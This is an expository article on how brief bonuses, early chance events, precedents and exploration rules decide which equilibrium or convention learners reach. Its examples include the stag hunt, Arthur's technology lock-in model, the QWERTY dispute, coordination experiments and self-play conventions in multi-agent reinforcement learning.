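# How small interventions during training steer learners toward particular equilibria or conventions

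## Games with several equilibria, and learners that settle in one

Equilibrium selection is the study of which stable outcome a group reaches when the game it plays has several. A game is any situation in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do, as when drivers choose a side of the road, firms set prices, or AI systems learn a task together. If the participants learn by trial and error, small events during the learning, such as a lucky early round, a temporary bonus, or a few participants who never change their behavior, can decide the outcome. Some of these events are accidental, but an operator who prefers one outcome can also offer a bonus deliberately.

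Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn from rewards in a shared environment, have mostly studied whether learning settles rather than which equilibrium it settles in. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that most of the field designs algorithms that reach some equilibrium, or works out how bad the worst one can be. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, find that researchers still know much less about how an algorithm's design affects which equilibrium it reaches. Economists and philosophers began studying equilibrium selection earlier, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

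### Equilibria and conventions

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Game theorists usually call this a Nash equilibrium, and they call it strict if any player who changes alone loses. The definition doesn't cover changes that several players make together, so everyone in an equilibrium may be worse off than they could be.

A coordination game is a game with several equilibria in which each player wants to match what the others do. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To restore a call, one party had to ring back while the other waited. Residents settled into having the original caller ring back, and the habit lasted about a decade, until the cutoffs ended. A rule that the person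 called should ring back, or the older of the two, would have worked nearly as well.

That habit was a convention, meaning an equilibrium that a population follows because each member expects the rest to follow it, even though others would have worked. On Lewis's account, how the expectation started doesn't matter. People may have agreed on the arrangement, found it by luck, or picked it because it stood out. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier studied the last of these. He asked people to name a time and place to meet a friend in New York without communicating, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). *Convention for One* (2026), a note arguing that a single person can have conventions with past and future selves, describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

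Reasoning alone does not always single out one equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) was the most ambitious attempt to make it do so. But if two friends want to meet at either of two equally good restaurants, the theory has each of them choose at random, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so they may end up at different ones. People break such ties using shared psychology or experience. A learning program has mostly experience to rely on, along with the starting values its designers gave it.

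### The stag hunt

Harsanyi and Selten did leave two ideas that the field still uses, and a stag hunt shows how they differ. The story comes from Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. It takes both of them to bring down a stag, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a hunter's own payoffs are these, with the same numbers for the partner:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
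|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria, since a hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 3 to 0 in the second. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag yields 4q on average and hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is the better choice only if q is above 3/4.

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it pays every player more than any other equilibrium does. Here that is the one where both players choose stag. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk dominant equilibrium is the one whose action pays more on average when the other player is equally likely to take either action. At q = 1/2, stag pays 2 on average and hare pays 3, so hare is risk dominant. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten favored payoff dominance, holding that rational players would choose stag, but by 1995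 Harsanyi had changed his mind and preferred risk dominance.

Lewis stated the threshold in a more general form. A player has decisive reason to do his part in an equilibrium only if he is confident enough that the others will do theirs. The payoffs determine how confident he must be, which is above 0.5 in one of Lewis's examples and above 0.9 in another. Lewis used this required confidence to measure how hard it is to coordinate on an equilibrium. By that measure, stag is harder to coordinate on than hare, because it requires confidence above 0.75 rather than above 0.25.

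Lewis counted hunters who always split up and catch rabbits as following a convention, though not a good one. The philosopher Seumas Miller disagrees because Lewis's definition requires everyone to prefer that the others conform, and a hare hunter does not care what the partner does. Miller is right about the preference, since a hare hunter in the table gets 3 either way. But each hunter still hunts hare because of what they expect from the other, which is enough for a convention in the broad sense.

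### How the learners learn

A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. After each round, it moves its estimate for the action it took a fraction of the way toward the payoff it received. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally explores by trying another. In the stag hunt, the estimate for hare settles at 3, and the estimate for stag hovers around 4q as long as the program keeps trying stag.

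If a program's stag estimate is 3.2 and each update moves it a tenth of the way toward the latest payoff, a single round in which the partner hunts hare cuts the estimate to 2.88. That is below 3, so the program now hunts hare except when it explores, and it takes two successful exploratory stag hunts to bring the estimate back above 3.

Policy-gradient methods adjust probabilities directly. If the learner hunts stag with probability p and its partner does so with probability q, the learner's expected payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p). Each update shifts p in the direction that raises this payoff. The slope in p is 4q − 3, so p rises if the partner hunts stag more than three quarters of the time and falls if the partner does so less often.

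A learner meets the "no-regret" standard if its average shortfall against its best fixed strategy in hindsight goes to zero. One common method that meets this standard is exponential weights, which makes an action more likely the more it has earned, or would have earned, so far. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability q, the logarithm of the odds of stag over hare changes each round, on average, in proportion to 4q − 3. So the 3/4 threshold applies to this rule too, although none of these programs needs to calculate it.

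Learners also differ in what they track. An independent learner tracks only the value of its own actions and treats the other learners as part of the environment. In the stag hunt it stores two numbers, and its estimate for stag combines the value of a stag with how often the partner has joined the hunt. A joint-action learner stores a value for every combination of actions, here 4, 0, 3 and 3, and separately estimates what the partner will do. If the partner hunts hare, the value of a joint stag hunt stays at 4 but the estimate of q falls, and once it is below 3/4 this learner also chooses hare. Zhang and colleagues build on joint-action values. One part of their system learns the values, and another treats them as the payoffs of a simple game and applies a rule that favours the equilibria the designer wants.

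### Basins of attraction

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a learning rule leads to it. In a large population whose members meet at random, a starting point is the share of the population that hunts stag, and the two basins meet at 3/4. Above that share, hunting stag has the higher payoff and spreads, while below it hunting hare spreads.

With two separate learners, the starting point is a pair of probabilities, p and q, and the boundary is a curve. The standard model for computing this curve is replicator dynamics, in which an action gains share in proportion to its advantage over the average. Exponential weights with small steps behaves almost the same way. In the stag hunt, p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(4q − 3), and q changes at the rate q(1 − q)(4p − 3).

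Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, solved equations of this kind for a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3. If all starting pairs are equally likely, 73.6% of them lead to hare and 26.4% to stag. Their method also works for a threshold of 3/4. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that the boundary between the two outcomes is the falling curve through p = q = 3/4 on which p³(1 − p) = q³(1 − q). The area below this curve is 1/4 + 3π/16, so about 83.9% of starting points lead to hare and 16.1% to stag.

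Two learners that both start above 3/4 always end in stag, and two that both start below it always end in hare. If one starts on each side, the result depends on which moves faster. Suppose one learner starts at 0.90 and the other at 0.55. The first begins to drift toward hare because its partner is below 3/4, while the second drifts toward stag because its partner is above it. The second crosses 3/4 before the first falls below it, so both end in stag. The margin is small, since with the first at 0.90, the boundary for the second is about 0.54. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, analyzes in general how one player's starting point can compensate for the other's. In two-action coordination games, the payoffs determine the whole basin, and a pair can be certain to reach an equilibrium even while one player is moving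 away from it. With more actions, the share of the basin that Hirota's test can certify shrinks quickly.

A small push can change which equilibrium learners reach when they are near the boundary. Two learners at 0.90 and 0.53 end up hunting hare, but raising the second by 0.02 leads them to hunt stag instead. If both are at 0.30, far from the boundary, the same increase only delays their move to hare. In a population of 1,000 with 745 stag hunters, converting ten more moves everyone toward stag. Converting ten has no lasting effect if the population starts with 300 stag hunters.

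The 16.1% figure also rests on all starting points being equally likely, which is seldom true in practice. A program that begins by choosing at random starts near 1/2, and two such programs start well inside the hare basin, as risk dominance would predict.

The game alone does not fix the boundary between equilibria either. Martucci and colleagues studied programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. The programs remember the previous round, and over a range of settings they can end in either an equilibrium that sustains cooperation or one of constant defection. Changing only how fast the programs revise their policies moves the boundary between these equilibria without removing either one. Slower revision helps cooperation in some versions of the game and defection in others, depending on the size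 of the estimated gains from switching on each side of the boundary.

### Small interventions and the removal test

An intervention can be small because it is brief, because it changes the game's payoffs only slightly, or because it applies to few of the learners. It can be small in one of these ways and not in another. A bonus of 0.4 each time a learner hunts stag, offered for a short time, changes payoffs only slightly but reaches every learner. Making ten agents in a thousand hunt stag forever involves few agents, but the intervention never ends.

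While the bonus lasts, stag has an expected payoff of 4q + 0.4, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Two learners that each play stag with probability 0.70 would have moved toward hare without the bonus, but now they move toward stag. Once both have passed 0.75, the operator can remove the bonus and they will continue to stag. If they had started at 0.30, the bonus would have had to exceed 1.8 to move them toward stag.

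One way to score such an intervention is by the probability that the learners enter the target basin. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, define this as the chance that, after a fixed number of training steps, the learners are inside a region from which theory guarantees that ordinary learning reaches the target. Someone must choose the target by deciding whether total payoff, fairness or something else matters, because the mathematics does not settle this. Experimenters estimate the probability by repeating the training from many starting points, with and without the intervention. They need many runs, because 27 successes out of 100 leave a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 36%. It also helps to check which starting points lead to a different equilibrium under the intervention. When Shcherbinin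 and colleagues enlarged the cooperative basin of a stag hunt by altering the learning rule, the gains were concentrated along the old boundary.

A score measured while the intervention is still running can be misleading, because the intervention may be keeping the learners at an outcome they would otherwise leave. The removal test is to withdraw the intervention, continue training, and see whether the outcome lasts.

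There is little reason to expect an outcome to last after an intervention ends if it is not an equilibrium of the unmodified game. Some player could gain by changing its action alone, and a learner that still explores, or that follows the slope of its payoff, will tend to find that gain. Suppose a one-round prisoner's dilemma pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the player who cooperated gets 0. A bonus of 2 for cooperating makes cooperation the better action whatever the other player does, by 5 to 4 or by 2 to 1. Without the bonus, defection is better again, by 4 to 3 or by 1 to 0, so the learners return to defecting. The stag hunt bonus was a fifth of the size, but its effect lasts because hunting stag together is an equilibrium even without the bonus.

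Theory supports this expectation. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, build on earlier results showing that only strict equilibria are both stable and attracting under a broad class of no-regret methods that includes exponential weights. Play that does not settle on a single point may still stay within a larger set of strategies, and they prove that such a set is stable and attracting exactly when no player can profit by moving out of it.

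The test can still give the wrong answer. An equilibrium will fail the test if the operator withdraws the bonus before the learners have crossed the boundary. An outcome that is not an equilibrium will seem to pass if the learners have stopped exploring, or if their updates have shrunk almost to nothing, because they would then stay wherever they were. The experimenter also has to be clear about what the unmodified game is. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but programs that remember the previous round can sustain it in the repeated game, so cooperation that outlasts a bonus in the repeated game may be an ordinary equilibrium.

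## Early chance events and precedents

A push like the stag hunt bonus can also come from chance. If people or programs respond to what others have done, those who happen to act first change the situation for everyone who follows. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and can drive on either side of the road. A few drivers' reflexes, or a dog running into the road, may put one side ahead. Once that side is far enough ahead, the remaining drivers join it.

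### Two technologies and a random queue

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) contains the best-known version of Arthur's model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order and each make one permanent choice. Half of the adopters (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Each adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to later adopters, for example because its makers learn how to improve it.

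Suppose two types of adopters, R and S, choose between technologies A and B. When both technologies are new, A is worth $95 more than B to an R adopter, and B is worth $95 more than A to an S adopter. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds $10 to its value. If A is nine adopters ahead, an S adopter still chooses B, because the lead adds only $90. If A is ten ahead, the S adopter chooses A, and so does every later adopter of either type, so the lead keeps growing. Likewise, B wins for good if it gets ten ahead. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that the process no longer leaves its state by itself, even if another state would be better.

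Until one technology locks in, A's lead rises by one with each R adopter and falls by one with each S adopter, and the two types are equally likely to arrive next. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on the model, treats this as the classic gambler's ruin problem. Lock-in occurs here when either technology leads by 10, so if A's lead is x, its chance of winning is (x + 10)/20. The race starts even, the first adopter moves the odds to 55–45 in favor of the technology it chooses, and a lead of five makes them 75–25. Lock-in takes 100 adopters on average, and a technology that locks in at that point has only 55 of them to its rival's 45.

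Someone who knows the payoffs can calculate the odds but can't predict the winner, because that depends on the order in which adopters arrive. If S adopters preferred B by only $45, A would need a lead of five to lock in and B would need a lead of ten, so A would win two times out of three.

Chance matters this much only because adoption raises a technology's value. If adoption had no effect on value, R adopters would always choose A and S adopters B, and the market would split close to evenly, since an early lead of ten is negligible among a million adopters. If adoption lowered a technology's value, as it does for hydroelectric power when good dam sites run out, adopters would switch to whichever technology was behind, so early leads would not last.

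The model also shows why timing matters for changing the outcome. When A is exactly ten ahead, a $6 subsidy can make an S adopter choose B. When A is thirty ahead, the subsidy must be more than $205. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot undo lock-in, while large ones may shift the whole market to the other technology and drive out the dominant one.

In this example neither technology is better overall, so lock-in does no harm. It can do harm if the technologies improve at different rates, even when every adopter has the same tastes. Suppose A is worth $100 at first and gains $1 with each adoption, while B starts at $90 and gains $3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 100 adoptions A is worth $200, but B would have been worth $390 if those adopters had chosen it instead. Subsidies to the first four adopters, of just over $10, $7, $4 and $1, would have been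 enough to establish B. After 100 adoptions of A, establishing B would take about $2,070 in subsidies, spread over 37 adopters.

In Arthur's model, adopters consider only the present, and the benefits of adoption grow without limit. He notes that if those benefits level off, both technologies can survive. If adopters look ahead, a widespread belief that one technology will win can make it win, which tends to worsen lock-in.

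### The Polya urn

Early chance events also have lasting effects in a simpler process, the Polya urn, but no option takes over. The urn starts with, say, one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls settles at a random value, which for this starting urn is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

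The early draws largely determine the final share of red balls. If eight of the first ten balls drawn are red, the urn then holds nine red and three blue, and the final share of red will average 75%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Adding five red balls before the first draw raises the expected final share from 50% to 86%. Adding them after 1,000 evenly split draws raises it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

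A simple reinforcement learner can behave exactly this way. Suppose a program chooses between two actions with probability proportional to the total reward it has earned from each so far, starting from one unit each. If both actions always give a reward of 1, the reward totals grow in the same way as the numbers of balls in the urn. The program may end up taking one action 90% of the time even though the other is just as good.

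In the urn, unlike in Arthur's market, no lead makes the next draw certain. Blue balls keep appearing at a steady rate however far ahead red is, so an early push changes the proportions without making one color take over. One color can take over, however, if the chance of adding a red ball rises more than in proportion to red's share. Arthur and two mathematicians proved a result of this kind, and the economic historian Paul David used it in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) to explain the layout of the typewriter keyboard.

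### The dispute over the keyboard

In David's account, Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter in the years up to 1873 because the metal bars that carried the letters kept jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon multiplied. Then touch typing appeared, adapted from the beginning to Remington's QWERTY machines. Typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in offices, and offices wanted machines that typists could use. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY.

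David believed the market had settled on "the wrong system." August Dvorak had patented a different keyboard layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s appeared to show that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys*, finding almost no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better. They repeated the argument for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the Navy study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists given extra QWERTY training gained 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first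 four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according to a later investigator, ran this one himself.

That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful trial in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists needed well over 25 four-hour days of training to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practiced on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of many typing contests in 1888 and 1889. Users of a rival machine won some of them, so QWERTY did not prevail merely because the only good typist happened to use it.

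Strong's trial is good evidence that an office should not have retrained its typists, but weaker evidence about which layout would have served beginners better, because everyone in the trial already knew QWERTY. The hundred hours his typists needed to recover their speed also support David's explanation of why a keyboard stays in use once people have learned it. Few people switched when computers let them change the layout in software, but that doesn't prove much, because they would still have had to retrain.

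The economist Neil Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, questions whether the layout was an accident. On early Remingtons, jams were most likely when two letters with neighboring typebars followed each other. Kay found that in *A Tale of Two Cities* this would happen about once in 860 words with QWERTY, compared with once in 14 with an alphabetical keyboard and once in 27 with Dvorak's. QWERTY therefore suited the machines of the 1870s very well. Later machines did not have the same jamming problem, so this advantage is no longer a reason to keep it. Arthur had described this as the most common real case, in which people adopt what suits the conditions of the time and keep it after those conditions change.

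In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David replies that his critics confused two questions, whether an outcome depends on history and whether it is inefficient. Either can be true without the other. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, adds that lock-in means entering the basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium, which may be the best one available. He says that Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as serious only if everybody would gain from leaving after paying all the costs of doing so. Such cases are bound to be rare, since people would already have left. But the costs of leaving can be a loss that a different start would have avoided.

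David's definition is right, but it does not resolve the problem with his example. The keyboard layout is a convincing case of a convention that lasts because people have learned it, but no one has proven that it is worse than the one it kept out.

### Precedents in the laboratory

Each historical competition happened only once, but experimenters can start the same game many times with different people and see whether the first rounds determine the rest.

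Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people play a game in which each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7. They each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it.

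In the first round, 31% of the players chose an effort of 7. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1, and the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups. Players who kept the same partner did far better, and 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7.

The payoffs explain much of the difference. If the others will either all choose 7 or include someone who chooses 1, then choosing 7 is a better bet than choosing 1 only when the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. That requires more than 50% confidence in a single partner, but more than 95% confidence in each of 15 others who decide independently. The basin of attraction of the best equilibrium therefore shrinks as the group grows, so one cautious player at the start can prevent a good precedent from forming.

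The experimenters also removed the cost of effort for a few rounds. Nearly everyone then chose 7, but effort collapsed again when the cost returned, so the outcome failed the removal test. Everyone choosing 7 was still an equilibrium, but its basin of attraction was so small that a few doubters were enough to move these large groups out of it.

A precedent is more stable if one person cannot disrupt it. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), groups of nine chose numbers from 1 to 7. Each player earned the most by matching the group's median, and everyone did better if the median was high. In the baseline game, the first round produced a median of 4 or 5. Ten rounds later, every group had the same median as in its first round. Players in a group that began at 5 kept earning $1.10 each per round, although they could have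 earned $1.30 at a median of 7.

An organizer can use this effect without changing the payoffs. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) used a minimum-effort game with groups of 12. Groups that started at full size fell to the lowest effort, as in the earlier experiment. Other groups began as a pair, which usually coordinated well, and then added members a few at a time. Some of these groups kept effort above the minimum as they grew to 12 if newcomers could see how the group had played so far, but coordination broke down when newcomers did not know the history. The size of the starting group therefore mattered less than whether newcomers had reason to expect the others to keep their effort high.

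### Separate training runs

Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves or with fixed training partners (self-play) also build precedents. Each run can end in a convention that works perfectly among agents trained together but fails with partners from outside the run. Researchers detect this through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players choose among ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play usually settles on one of the nine by chance, so agents from two such runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both agents chose the tenth lever, they would score 0.9 every time.

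The same thing happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained by self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their own partners, but about 2.5 with partners from other training runs. Each run had developed its own code for what a hint meant, and partners from other runs misread it.

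Their remedy, Other-Play, shuffles labels that do not matter to the game, such as card colors, separately for each partner during training. A code that gives red a special meaning then stops working, so the agents have to find conventions that still work after the shuffling. Cross-play scores rose to about 15 with Other-Play, and to about 22 when the agents also practiced predicting their own cards. With the prediction exercise alone, scores reached nearly 18, so arbitrary color codes were only part of the problem.

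Other-Play needs a designer who can specify which labels are interchangeable, but many games have no such symmetry. *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud, 2024) studies one such game, in which many Q-learners each choose between two options, and each learner's choice helps some of the others and hurts the rest. If these effects are sufficiently mutual, the learners can settle, but the number of possible equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players. A slightly different start can lead to a different equilibrium, with different winners and losers. The learners do better than they would by choosing at random, but clearly worse than the best arrangement.

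However, learners are more likely to reach some conventions by chance than others. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses a matching game with four conventions that all give the same reward. Two consist of a single action each, one includes two interchangeable actions, and the largest includes six. Most of a population of agents trained by self-play ended up in the six-action convention, and only a few found the single-action ones.

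Two untrained agents that pick among the ten actions at random both land in the largest convention 36% of the time, and in a given single-action convention only 1% of the time. An action from the largest convention succeeds against a random partner six times in ten, compared with one time in ten for a single-action convention. Early estimates therefore favor the largest convention, just as they favor hare in the stag hunt, because each has the higher expected payoff while the partner's choice is still unpredictable. The preference does no harm here in self-play, because all four conventions give the same reward.

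Conventions that agents reach by chance in self-play put them at a disadvantage when they meet outsiders. Sriraman and colleagues trained a further agent to cooperate with a population spread unevenly over four conventions, then tested it with partners spread evenly over them. Grouping the population by convention and drawing training partners equally from each group raised the return by up to 40%. A designer can therefore correct for the accidents of self-play by changing which partners the next learner meets, without changing the rewards.

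The main ConventionPlay method trains an agent with some partners that know a single convention and others that can adapt to several, so the agent learns to test whether a partner will follow it to a better one. Sriraman and colleagues compared it with earlier methods in a matching game whose conventions have different payoffs, using a scale where 100 is the highest possible payoff. The earlier methods that did best with inflexible partners scored about 37 with them, but only 24 to 26 with adaptable ones. One version of ConventionPlay scored 36.6 with inflexible partners and 52.6 with adaptable ones. It usually tried other conventions for three to six rounds before accepting its partner's, while most of the other methods did so within three. The extra rounds were wasted when the partner knew only the worst convention.

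## Persistent exploration and which equilibrium lasts

Adopters in Arthur's model choose once and never reconsider. Learning programs usually keep exploring, so a group of them can leave any equilibrium if enough members happen to try something else at about the same time. If exploration never stops, an early accident still decides where the group goes first, but the time it spends in each equilibrium over the long run depends on how easily exploration dislodges the group from it.

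Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced a way to analyze this in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990). They let random errors continue forever and asked where the system spends its time as the errors become very rare. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time stays above zero in that limit. An error here is any departure from the action that currently looks best, so deliberate exploration counts too. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Kandori, Mailath and Rob applied the idea to populations playing symmetric two-action games and found that when such a game has two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one prevails. Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, from the same year, gave a method that also handles games with more equilibria.

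### Counting errors

Suppose ten players are in the stag hunt from earlier, with payoffs of 4 for a joint stag hunt, 0 for a lone one and 3 for hare. At each step, one random player looks at what the other nine are doing and picks the better action, but with a small probability ε picks the other one by mistake. Stag is better if at least seven of the other nine hunt stag, because 7/9 is above the threshold of 3/4 and 6/9 is below it.

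The tipping point is a group with exactly seven stag hunters. A hare hunter who reconsiders sees seven others hunting stag and joins them, while a stag hunter who reconsiders sees only six and switches to hare, so the group's direction depends on who reconsiders first. Reaching this point takes seven errors if everyone starts with hare, but only three if everyone starts with stag.

If errors are rare, seven of them close together are far less likely than three, roughly ε⁷ compared with ε³. Under this rule, the group is at all-stag exactly (ε/(1 − ε))⁴ times as often as at all-hare in the long run. With an error rate of 10%, the group is at all-stag once for every 6,561 times it is at all-hare. With an error rate of 1%, it is there about once for every 96 million. All-hare is therefore the only stochastically stable state, even though all-stag gives everyone a higher payoff.

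In game theory, the resistance of a move from one equilibrium to another is the smallest number of errors that can cause it. In a large population, the resistances here are proportional to the widths of the two basins of attraction, 3/4 and 1/4. The risk dominant equilibrium of a two-action game has the wider basin, so it is harder to leave.

### Errors that depend on the state

The argument so far assumes that errors are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that this assumption is hard to defend if errors are supposed to be experiments. Players who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while players in a worse equilibrium may experiment to try to reach the better one.

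In the ten-player stag hunt, suppose players err 10% of the time when hare is the better choice and 0.1% of the time when stag is, so that one error in the stag basin is as rare as three in the hare basin. Leaving all-stag still takes three errors, but together they are as rare as nine errors in the hare basin. Leaving all-hare takes only seven, so hare is now the easier equilibrium to leave, and the group spends about 99% of its time with at least eight players hunting stag.

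Bergin and Lipman proved that, for any game and any chosen equilibrium, some pattern of small error rates will make the group spend nearly all its time in that equilibrium. Other patterns will divide its time among several equilibria in any chosen proportions. Rare errors alone therefore don't favor one equilibrium over another, and the prediction depends on how error rates are assumed to vary.

The reversal requires error rates that shrink at different speeds. If errors in the stag basin are always a tenth as common as in the hare basin, the count goes back to 7 against 3, and hare still prevails in the limit. However, the limit is a poor guide to behavior at error rates people actually use, such as 20%, where a tenfold difference can matter a great deal. With a 20% error rate everywhere, the ten players spend only 0.3% of their time with eight or more hunting stag. Cutting the rate in the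 stag basin to 2% raises this to 49%. If both rates then fall tenfold, to 2% in the hare basin and 0.2% in the stag basin, the figure drops to about 0.015%.

Several economists replied by modeling why errors vary. In *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (2002), Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull assume that players can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, which takes effort. Error rates then differ between states, but not enough to overturn the result of Mailath and colleagues, so the risk dominant equilibrium still lasts. A single error lowers a player's payoff by 1 at all-stag but by 3 at all-hare. Players are therefore more careful in the hare state, while Bergin and Lipman's reversal requires them to be less careful there.

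A common rule called log-linear learning has the same effect. It makes the probability of an error fall exponentially with the payoff the player would give up, so how hard an equilibrium is to leave depends on the total payoff given up along the way. Starting from all-hare, the first player to switch gives up 3, and each later one gives up a little less because more partners are available. Players give up about 11.7 in total over the seven switches needed to leave all-hare, compared with about 1.7 over the three needed to leave all-stag.

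The economist Lawrence Blume considered the case where a group experiments less in a state the more often it has visited that state. As Bergin and Lipman describe his result, several outcomes can then last, because the states a group happens to visit early become hard to leave. Early accidents again affect which outcome lasts, even though experiments never stop entirely.

In the stag hunt, the hare equilibrium lasts if players are less likely to make errors that would lose them more payoff, whereas the stag equilibrium can last if players experiment less when they are doing well. Which description fits people is an empirical question, but the designer of a learning program can choose how the program explores.

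### How long the switch takes

Long-run shares of time are of little use if the long run is too long. For the ten players with equal error rates in every state, the average number of steps to get from one equilibrium to the other is as follows, with one player reconsidering at each step:

| Error rate | From all-stag to all-hare | From all-hare to all-stag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 159 | about 1 million |
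| 1% | about 44,000 | about 4 trillion |

When exploration continues, the result of the removal test therefore depends on the error rate and the size of the population. Suppose an operator uses a bonus to bring the ten players to stag and then withdraws it. At a 10% error rate, they return to hare after reconsidering about 16 times each, on average. At a 1% error rate, the return takes about 4,400 reconsiderations each. In a population of 1,000 whose members can all meet one another, leaving stag takes 250 errors close together in time. At a 1% error rate, only about ten players are typically in error at once, so stag would last for any practical length of time, even though it is not stochastically stable.

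Glenn Ellison made this criticism in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993). If everyone can meet everyone, the wait for the risk-dominant equilibrium grows exponentially with population size. But if people deal only with their neighbors, the wait can be short even in a very large population.

Suppose 1,000 stag hunters stand in a ring and each hunts only with the two players on either side. One of them switches to hare by mistake. A neighbor who now reconsiders has one partner hunting stag and one hunting hare, which makes hare the better choice. Once the neighbor switches, the two hare hunters give each other a reason to continue, and hare spreads around the ring without further errors. Moving the ring from hare back to stag takes at least 500 errors. Two adjacent hare hunters never switch except by error, so at least every second player must err before the rest will move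 to stag.

Local interaction thus speeds up the move to hare but not the move to stag. Once an operator has brought learners to an equilibrium that is payoff dominant but not risk dominant, the operator can make it last longer by having each learner meet many partners.

### Choosing how learners explore

Zhang and colleagues used a system that applies rules for simple games to games with several stages, and showed that changing the exploration rule can change the outcome. In their two-stage stag hunt, players earn 3.75 each if both choose stag in both stages and 1 each if both hunt hare. Over 100 runs of each rule, with 10,000 updates per run, log-linear learning moved toward hare, while a rule that Jason Marden and colleagues had designed moved toward stag.

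In Marden's rule, each player is either content or discontent. A content player almost always repeats its last action, while a discontent one picks an action at random. After a change, players with higher payoffs are more likely to become content, so the group tends to settle on the actions with the highest total payoff.

That outcome need not be an equilibrium. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation gives the players 6 in total, one-sided defection gives 4 and mutual defection gives 2, so the rule favors mutual cooperation. If the operator later switched to ordinary learning, cooperation would fail the removal test, while stag in the stag hunt would last until ordinary errors dislodged it. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a rule that avoids this problem by choosing only among equilibria. Their guarantees require players to observe each other's actions and apply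 only in the limit, with no bound on how long learning takes.

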